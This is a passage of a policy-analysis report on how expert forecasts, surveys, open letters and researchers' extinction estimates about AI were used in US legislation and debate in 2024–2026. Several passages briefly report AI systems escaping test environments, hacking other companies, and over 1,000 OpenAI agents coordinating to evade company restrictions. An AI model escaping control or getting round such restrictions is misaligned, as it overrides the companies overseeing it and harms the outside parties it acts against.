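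Regulators can also use conditional estimates to value a safeguard. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, they would avoid at least 850 expected deaths a year, and possibly far more. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that, if AI gave more science graduates the ability to make such viruses and plan attacks, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This increase is also 0.85 points, but the report equates it to 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion, which implies that the average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people. A regulator therefore needs an estimate of severity as well as probability.

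Conditional estimates are easy to misread as statements about cause and effect. An expert who learns that AI has matched top virologists on a test may conclude that AI is advancing quickly in general, including in ways the test doesn't measure. Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would then reflect that broader conclusion, and removing that one skill from a model would reduce the risk by less than 1.2 points. This might also explain why the experts estimated a slightly higher risk if AI scored well on the test than if half of non-experts could make live influenza, which sounds much more dangerous. With only 46 experts, the difference could also be due to chance.

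*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that calculating risk directly from a model's capabilities is infeasible because the links between them are too complex. Its method therefore uses expert estimates of how much AI adds to a risk. The experts first complete calibration exercises, and superforecasters take part to question their reasoning.

### When the assumption came true

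Most participants expected that AI would not match top virologists on a test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Briefly's headline *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict* describes a prediction about today's AI that the experts had not made. The headline combines their estimate for an imagined situation with a test result they had not seen. Together, these imply a current risk of 1.5% only if the experts would keep the same estimate after learning how the situation came about.

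There are signs that many would not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar epidemic in 2028. The median estimate was again 0.3%, although o3 had matched virologists on the test months earlier. This is only a rough check, because the two surveys had different respondents and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But if experts really thought the test result raised the risk fivefold, the later median should have been at least somewhat higher.

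The same forecasters predicted the results of an experiment by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. A randomly chosen group could use language models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of the group with AI and 12% of the other group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists were furthest off, with forecasts of 40% and 30%, while superforecasters expected 16% and 8%.

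Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of that size is sensible because the experiment doesn't show that AI is useless to novices. It recorded only about four successes with AI and five without it, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it used models from mid-2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models performed as well as experts or better on computer-based biology tasks.

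So forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. A rule tied to the virology test would have taken effect in 2025, but one tied to the laboratory experiment would not. The experiment is closer to the harm, but it takes months, and companies may release better models in that time. A regulator could use the quick test as a warning and the experiment to decide on costly restrictions. Parry and colleagues already have estimates for this purpose. If a repeat of the experiment found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%.

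### How much risk officials would accept

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, asked people in national security how large they thought the risk from AI was and whether it was acceptable, because even a perfect estimate of risk doesn't tell a government whether to accept it. Its project page, *AI Risk Barometer*, compares this work to that of Arthur Compton, the Manhattan Project physicist who had to consider what chance of a catastrophic accident was low enough to go ahead with a nuclear test.

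*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports survey answers from 111 people, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, and they included former under secretaries and retired generals. IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and participants' recommendations, and paid respondents $150 to complete a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes. Almost a third of those invited completed it, about twice the response rate of the AI Impacts surveys.

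A good response rate from a hand-picked list doesn't make the sample representative. The report acknowledges that its sample probably includes too many people who regard AI as an important policy issue. The foreword suggests that IST chose the sample size to avoid bias in either direction, but sample size can't prevent that kind of bias.

The survey defined a catastrophe as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that 40% of respondents gave this at least a 5% chance. The full report instead gives the share who put the chance at 10% or higher, which was 26%. Most respondents answered below 5%, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Ten million deaths is roughly a thousandth of humanity and a hundredth of the toll in the Forecasting Research Institute's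 questions about catastrophes, so one would expect this survey's estimates to be higher.

IST also asked how large a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. The largest group, 35% of respondents, said less than 1%. Another 26% said 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to give a figure.

Only 56 people gave a usable answer to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than the one they would accept, 16% put both in the same range, and 39% put the risk in a lower range. The first two groups make up the survey's best-known result, that 61% consider the risk at or above the level they would accept. That is about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample.

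The 16% are hard to interpret. Someone who estimates the risk at 1–5% and would accept a risk of 1–5% may put it just above or just below their limit. The report's text also describes the tolerance question as asking for the highest acceptable risk, while a chart caption describes it as asking for the level that would be unacceptable. The safer summary is that 25 of the 56 people put the risk clearly above their limit.

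### What a tolerance question adds

Asking people both how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept helps a government tell whether a dispute is about facts or values. Suppose two officials both put the chance of a catastrophe at 3%, but one would accept up to 1% and the other up to 10%. They would often vote differently on restrictions, but a survey that asked only about likelihood would show them in agreement. If they instead would both accept up to 5% but put the chance at 1% and 10%, more research might resolve their disagreement.

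National security officials have no known skill at forecasting AI, but part of their job is deciding which risks are worth taking. The limits they would set on acceptable risk may therefore be more informative than their probability estimates. Those limits are still value judgements, and they can't settle what risks the public should have to accept.

An official who puts the risk above their limit also need not want the US to slow down. The risk question covered AI catastrophes from any source, and 72% of respondents ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats. An official with a limit of 5% might put the risk at 10% if the US stays in the lead and at 9% if it slows down while China continues. Both estimates are well above the limit, but slowing down would reduce the risk by only one percentage point. To learn whether officials think a slowdown is worth it, IST would have to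 ask for the risk under each policy, as the epidemic study did with safeguards.

When asked about the balance between speed and safety in AI development, 38% of respondents chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Comparing these answers with the same people's limits would show whether those who consider the risk too high want to go slower.

### From the report to the press release

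Several results were described differently in public than in the report. In the report, 61% "of those who answered both questions" put the risk at or above their limit. The Institute for Security and Technology omitted this qualification from its press release and attributed the view to "a majority of national security experts".

Respondents had also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, and the middle half of the answers fell between 15% and 75%. The press release said that "33% expected that scenario to occur", which presents the median probability as a share of respondents. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes the launch event, where the report's lead author went further and said respondents were "very confident" that it would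 happen. A median of 33% means that the typical respondent thought it probably would not.

A speaker at the same event said that 70% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's web page for the survey, 33% thought so and another 37% expected it within two to three years. Only 25 people answered that part of the survey, so 33% is about eight people.

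The survey's less dramatic results may be more useful to officials. Cybersecurity Dive led its report with the slow response to AI threats, gaps in the law and the government's dependence on industry expertise. Respondents could draw on their own experience of these subjects.

### The Future of Life Institute's role

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the survey, and IST also describes it as a partner. In 2025 the non-profit published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its national security lead called the survey results a "wake up call for policymakers" in the press release and recommended policies based on them at the launch.

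This gives readers a reason to check the survey, but there is no sign that the funder altered the results. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also advised on the questions. The report includes findings that don't help a campaign for international limits, such as low estimates of extinction risk and respondents' having less faith in international coordination than in any other safeguard. Exaggerations in the publicity mostly made the results sound more alarming, but a think tank that wants attention has reasons to exaggerate whoever funds it.

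As with the AI Impacts surveys, funding may influence the choice of questions more than the answers. IST asked how much risk of catastrophe people would accept for AI leadership. It could also have asked how much risk of falling behind China they would accept for safety. Some respondents would probably have been over their limit on that question too, and a supporter of faster development could have publicized that result in a press release. Asking each half of the sample a different version would show how much the 61% depends on the choice of question.

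Any error from the survey's timing probably runs in the other direction. IST closed the survey just before AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and acted against real systems. The lead author said in the press release that these incidents would surely have influenced the results.

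## Risk statements in speeches, committee reports and bills

Legislators who want to show that AI could be catastrophic have mostly quoted famous people. Many of the quotations come from two 2023 texts, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.

### What the signatories agreed to

The Future of Life Institute published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. More than 1,000 people signed that month, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The Center for AI Safety published its statement two months later, with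 signatures from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The letter makes a specific request but gives only vague reasons for it. Much of its argument consists of questions, including "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" and others about propaganda and jobs. Someone who thinks AI could never cause extinction could have signed it out of concern about propaganda. The statement names extinction as the risk but asks only that the world make preventing it a priority. A signatory might want to fund more safety research, ban advanced AI, or build it before less careful rivals do.

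Agreeing with one text therefore doesn't imply agreeing with the other. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the statement but not the letter. Signing also didn't oblige anyone to act. Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after it came out. His signature is poor evidence that he would have paused alone, though he could fairly reply that a pause makes sense only if everyone joins.

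### One sentence in two speeches

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. She urged lawmakers to adopt the EU's AI Act as soon as possible and proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the same sentence in an October speech, a week before he hosted a summit on AI safety. He called losing control of AI an extreme and unlikely case, said some experts thought it would never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. He announced a government institute to test AI models but said Britain would not rush to regulate.

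The two leaders used the same sentence to support quick legislation in Brussels and a slower approach in London. Neither misused it, since it contains no probability or policy recommendation. But Sunak gave his audience a better idea of expert opinion because he mentioned that experts disagree.

### SB 1047 in the California Senate

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities, follow a written safety protocol and be able to shut them down. The California Senate Judiciary Committee heard it on 2 April 2024. The committee's analysis quotes the extinction statement and, at length, the pause letter, and introduces them as responses to "the existential risks that many believe unfettered AI advancement poses". After naming famous signatories, the committee concludes that "the need to respond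 to these potential harms now is evident".

The committee names Russell, Musk and Wozniak as signatories of the pause letter, and Hinton, Bengio and four people from AI companies as signatories of the statement. It lists no one under both. A legislator reading quickly could easily think that Altman had backed a pause.

Signatures can show that many prominent people are worried, but not that action is needed now. For that, the committee cites the Center for New American Security, a think tank, which argued that AI advances faster than policymakers can respond, so rules made only after concrete harm occurs will almost certainly come too late. This is a good reason to take precautions that impose little burden, even if the risk is small. Whether more burdensome precautions are justified depends on the size of the risk, and neither text includes an estimate of it.

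The committee also misdescribes the extinction statement as highlighting the risk from "unethical AI development". The statement doesn't mention ethics or say how AI might cause extinction. A legislator who thinks the problem is unethical companies might want to punish the worst ones, but testing every developer's systems makes more sense if well-meaning developers could also lose control of theirs.

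All three open expert texts in the analysis came from groups that supported the bill or had an affiliate that did. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliate of the statement's publisher, was one of the bill's three co-sponsors. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it and often help to write it. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, supported the bill and asked for stricter versions of some provisions. It had also published the Asilomar Principles, a 2017 text with more than 1,000 endorsers that the committee cites for its warning that AI's risks may be "catastrophic or existential". The committee lists the groups' positions on the bill but does not point out their connection to the texts.

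The open letter's publishers chose its wording, and sceptical researchers had no equivalent statement to sign. The signatures are still real, and quoting one's own open letter is ordinary advocacy. The analysis also includes direct comments on SB 1047 from Hinton, who called it "a very sensible approach", and Bengio, who called it practical. These comments are better evidence of their views on the bill than the letter is.

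Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wrote that the bill dealt with "imagined threats of machines run amok" that had "no basis in reality". The committee replies that this "stands in direct contrast" to what industry leaders and leading academics have said in public, and quotes the extinction statement again. The statement shows that serious people believe in the danger, but it is a weak answer to the claim that the danger is imaginary, because many eminent people can share a mistaken belief.

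The Center for AI Safety's own letter of support contained a better reply. It quoted METR, a non-profit that had tested early versions of leading models, as saying it was "no longer obvious" that systems more capable than GPT-4 and Claude could not copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. This is still a judgement, but it comes from people who had run relevant tests, and it concerns the next generation of models, which the bill was meant to cover.

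The committee used the companies' words more effectively when it discussed whether the bill was workable. Chamber of Progress had called the bill's requirements "hopelessly unworkable". The committee pointed out that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their systems before release and protect them against theft. Those companies can't easily argue that these steps are impossible, although they may still object to penalties for doing them badly.

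### SB 1047 in the Assembly

By June the bill had passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 and moved to the Assembly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, credits the Senate committee and repeats its discussion of the 2023 texts almost word for word, including the mistake about unethical development. Legislators who read both documents therefore got only one account of expert opinion.

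The new expert text was *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published that month by current and former employees of AI companies. The analysis opens with three paragraphs from it, in which the employees list several risks, from deeper inequality to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". On the next page, the committee describes the amended bill as a strong framework for oversight "in the face of" that outcome. It quotes the phrase again without the other risks, treating the last possibility on the employees' list as the bill's main subject.

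The employees' main demand, that companies let staff raise safety concerns without retaliation, was more relevant to SB 1047 than their remark about extinction was, because the bill included protections for whistleblowers. Employees know whether their contracts stop them from speaking, so they were good witnesses on this point even if their forecasts of extinction were worthless.

The Assembly committee relied on technical evidence rather than famous names when deciding which models to cover. The bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, about ten times as many as the best models of the time had needed. The committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a disaster on the scale the bill addressed, and warned that models above the threshold might also be harmless.

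The committee found a more serious problem with the rule for modified models. Someone who retrained an existing model would become responsible for it only after using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, almost a third of the amount that defined a covered model. The committee compared this with GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to a leak that the committee treated with caution. OpenAI's guidance suggested that further training on about 200,000 tokens, roughly one 65-millionth of that amount, could begin to change a model's behaviour. An outsider could therefore alter a model substantially while the original developer remained responsible for it. The committee proposed letting a state agency revise both thresholds from 2027.

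This rough calculation helped justify a change in the bill, which more signatures could not have done. Neither committee cites a survey of AI researchers in its discussion.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Newsom agreed that the matter was urgent but wrote that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. The warnings had helped put AI risk on the governor's agenda, but they didn't establish whether a model's size should determine if it was regulated.

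### From "many believe" to "well documented"

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate advanced AI, and Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *CalCompute* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill, does not mention the pause letter or the extinction statement. It describes the benefits and "existential risks" of AI as "well documented" without citing a source. Its only footnote is to a newspaper article about universities that can't afford enough computing power.

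A year earlier, the same committee had written of existential risks that "many believe" AI poses. Perhaps its staff thought the debate over SB 1047 had settled the matter, and they may not have needed much evidence for a bill that at this stage mainly protected whistleblowers. But a reader who wanted to check the claim had more information to work with in 2024.

By September 2025 the expert group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had reported, and its work had become the main evidence for SB 53. Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the state was no longer relying only on people who had favoured the earlier bill.

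The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) includes two accounts of what the group found. Wiener's office writes that the experts emphasised the "growing evidence" for severe risks such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A letter from the bill's supporters quotes the experts as writing that some risks have "unclear but growing evidence". Wiener's office leaves out "unclear", which is a large part of the message.

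The supporters otherwise used the report carefully. They matched four of its recommendations to provisions in the bill: published safety protocols, reports on pre-release tests, an incident reporting system, and whistleblower protections. They also acknowledged that the experts had not endorsed any particular bill. Such recommendations are much closer to what a legislature needs than a sentence about extinction, because the experts had considered which measures would be useful.

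These measures also make sense if the evidence is unclear. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, and a state office must publish an annual summary. This should give future legislators records to consult as well as opinions. The Senate passed an earlier version 37 to 0, the Assembly passed the amended bill 45 to 7, and Newsom signed it.

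New York's legislature passed a similar measure, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The state measures all cover harm on a far smaller scale than the expert texts and surveys about extinction:

| Measure | Smallest harm covered |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties", or $500 million in damage from some causes |
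| SB 53, April 2025 | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53, September 2025, as summarised for the Senate | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |

Extinction would kill more than 100 million times as many people as the smallest disaster covered by the final version of SB 53. A researcher could support all of these measures while putting the chance of extinction at zero, and one who puts it at 20% might think them far too weak.

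### Hinton's figure in a federal bill

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begins with findings, which set out why Congress is acting. One finding cites Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will "wipe us out".

If Congress passed the bill, it would formally find that Hinton put the risk at 10–20%, which is easier to defend than finding that his estimate is correct. But the bill gives no time span for the estimate, and it leaves out Hinton's higher independent impression and his remark that such estimates are wild guesses. Anyone who reads only the bill would think the estimate more reliable than Hinton does.

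Hinton is one of ten people whom the bill cites for warnings of "catastrophic consequences", and the only one cited for a probability of extinction. Six of the entries are mainly about jobs, including a forecast by the chief executive of Ford that AI will eliminate half of US white-collar jobs. The bill cites Demis Hassabis's prediction that the AI revolution will be ten times bigger and faster than the industrial revolution, which is not necessarily a warning. The entry for Mark Zuckerberg records only that he is building a data centre the size of Manhattan, not anything he said.

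A second list names people who have called for regulation or "reasonable pauses", and some of them set conditions that the bill doesn't meet. Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too. Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. The bill would stop construction in the US whether or not anyone else stopped. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. The ban is meant to put pressure on those countries, but it falls well short of the agreement Hassabis and Amodei had in mind.

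This list also includes the pause letter, whose signatories asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. By 2026, companies had released many such models. The letter shows that people had called for a pause before, but it gives no reason to think that stopping construction would work better than limiting training. If construction stopped, a company could still train new models in its existing data centres.

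The rest of the bill does not depend on Hinton's number. The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that expressly ended it. Those laws would have to ensure that the government approves AI products before release, and that new data centres create union jobs without raising electricity bills or worsening climate change. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is impossible could support the moratorium solely to prevent higher electricity bills. The sponsors' publicity was similarly broad. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* described the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", while Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported its aims as protecting workers, consumers and the environment.

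Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. Her first examples of harm in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) are government surveillance and sexually explicit deepfakes. But the bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has the same findings as the Senate bill, including Hinton's figure. Both bills give Musk's wealth "as of the date of introduction" as $826.6 billion, although they were introduced three months apart, so nobody seems to have revisited the findings before reusing them.

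A bill can also assert a risk without quoting anyone. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in the U.S. Senate by the Republican Josh Hawley, declares that advancing AI presents "significant risks" to national security, public safety and other interests. It would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. The declaration gives readers no source to check, but the case for finding out how dangerous AI is doesn't depend on whether Hinton's estimate is right.

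### A ban argued from incidents

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar based their next bill on different evidence. Sanders' office announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, during a month of warnings from inside the AI companies. The announcement describes recent incidents in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that AI systems had escaped their control and hacked other companies. In the most striking case, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement contains no survey and no probability of extinction.

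The sponsors also hold the companies to their promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" if its technology became too dangerous to operate, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar commitments. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Casar objecting that voluntary commitments based on companies' own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry".

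Incidents are better evidence than forecasts for the claim that companies can't always control their systems, because investigators can establish what happened. They are weaker evidence that a future system could destroy humanity, because that would take far more than hacking a company. To draw that conclusion from incidents, legislators still need somebody's judgement about how much more capable AI will become and whether safeguards will keep up. The sponsors also rely on such a judgement but don't say how confident they are in it.

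*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, describes prison sentences of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes it as a system that "exceeds" human ability, which leaves out AI that is only as capable as people. The difference could determine whether the ban applies to an existing system or to one that nobody has built. An expert asked how dangerous superintelligence is would need to know which definition to use.

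Employees of AI companies publicly supported the ban. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, as saying that an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Another supporter, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", but did not say which he expected.

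Experts could also influence when a ban ends. The moratorium bill quotes the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Hinton and Bengio signed. Under that statement, a ban would be lifted once there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban. If a legislature adopted the statement's version, it would have to decide how to measure consensus, and a survey would be an obvious choice. It would then have to specify in the law what happens if most experts don't reply.

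The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump opposed strict controls. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Where the surveys are missing

AI Impacts published the results of its 2022 and 2023 surveys before the first SB 1047 hearing, but the two California committees used none of its figures in their case for the bill. The published case for SB 53 and the sponsors' cases for the two 2026 federal bills don't use them either. Even the claim that "half of AI researchers" see at least a 10% chance of extinction, which was well known by then, is absent. The only probability of extinction in these documents is Hinton's.

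These records cover only one state and one Congress, so officials elsewhere may have cited the surveys. But they suggest that the figures have mattered less in legislation than one would expect from their press coverage.

Bill sponsors probably have practical reasons for quoting well-known people instead of citing surveys. A warning from the head of an AI company helps them counter that company's lobbyists in a way that an anonymous survey response can't. Senators can also explain who Hinton is more quickly than they can explain a median. And a 5% risk of extinction may sound reassuringly low to people who haven't thought about what extinction would mean.

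Citing a survey would still have improved the Senate committee's analysis of SB 1047. The committee wrote that "many" believe in existential risks from AI, which could mean a vocal minority or nearly the whole field. The committee could have reported the 2023 survey's median of 5%, along with the wide spread of answers and the low response rate. This would have supported the claim that concern was common and shown legislators how much researchers disagreed.

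### Objections to relying on famous names

Sponsors can choose the experts who agree with them. The Senate committee named Hinton and Bengio as winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It didn't mention Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the 2018 award with them and had publicly dismissed fears that AI would wipe out humanity. The opponents it quoted were trade associations, so legislators saw eminent scientists supporting the bill and lobbyists opposing it. Committee staff can reply that they summarise the letters they receive and that no scientist had written to oppose the bill in time, but they had looked beyond the letters to find the 2023 texts and could have found a dissenting scientist the same way.

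Others suspect the executives' motives. Warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is, and strict rules may hurt small rivals more than large companies. Chamber of Progress argued that SB 1047 would entrench the biggest developers. This suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio, who didn't run AI companies, gave warnings too. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 a little over a year after Altman signed the statement.

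The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies raised more practical objections, arguing that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, that the thresholds would soon be obsolete, and that the bill did not make clear which "best practices" developers had to follow. An expert on neural networks has no special authority on how to draft a statute, and most signatories had never been asked about these provisions. The Senate committee partly agreed with the Chamber, calling parts of the bill "overly vague", and the Assembly committee rewrote several of them. Both committees sensibly treated the warnings as a reason to act and then argued about the details separately.

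It is also somewhat ironic to base a case for democratic control on the words of billionaires. The moratorium bill quotes the pause letter's line that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" among statements by Musk, Altman and Amodei. Sanders could answer that he is calling them as witnesses and leaving the decision to Congress. But a witness's opinion is only as good as the reasons behind it, and the bill's findings omit those reasons, apart from a few general remarks.

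## One researcher's estimate and the US political response, September 2026

Five days after Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence, a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, and a senior colleague gave a numerical estimate of the danger. Congress responded to that estimate faster than it had to years of surveys.

### The resignation and the reply

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the companies'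 safety work inadequate under so much competitive pressure, rather than fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems.

Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was right. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system act as people intend, and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He considered the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*.

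Other researchers backed them. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% risk "a not unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who was returning there in a safety role, gave no probability but warned that "most people could die" if companies built superintelligence without better safety methods.

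### Congress, the president and the companies

Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. The Republican Nathaniel Moran was more cautious, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and that policymaking should be prudent.

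One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker thought people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility, but still supported a select committee because it would save the lawmaker's staff from having to learn about AI.

The most specific proposals were older than the estimate. Sanders and Casar had already announced their ban, Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu had a bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems, and six House members from both parties had proposed independent security audits in July. Hubinger's post gave the sponsors a new argument for these proposals but can't have prompted them. The new requests were mostly for a meeting or a committee, and the case for either hardly depends on the exact size of the risk.

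Republican leaders showed little urgency. The House had four days left in session before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Common Dreams quoted a complaint that the Senate committee responsible for technology, which Cruz chairs, had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. The empty schedule is weak evidence of indifference, since committees often announce hearings only a week or two ahead.

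On 10 September, reporters asked President Trump whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, and he replied, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He said he worried about losing to China, and put the US lead at about a year. The argument about China doesn't require a low estimate of the risk, because someone who agreed with Hubinger's 10% could still think it would be worse if a Chinese company developed the technology first.

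Trump had sounded more open to regulation in July, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment. *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him as saying "We're looking at controls", but he also warned against restrictions that would put the US second.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. He proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators permanent access to their offices and systems, and that democratic governments coordinate the pace of development and try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI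 companies endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period. Trump said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger.

The companies had started to change their positions before Hubinger's post. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Hubinger's estimate therefore did not cause the industry's shift, although the public alarm may have affected its timing.

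### From "I personally" to "AI insiders"

Hubinger used "we" when stating the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" when giving the probability. His post is evidence that some of his colleagues take extinction seriously, but not that they would put its probability above 10%. Marks gave no number and described the outcome more broadly, as extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

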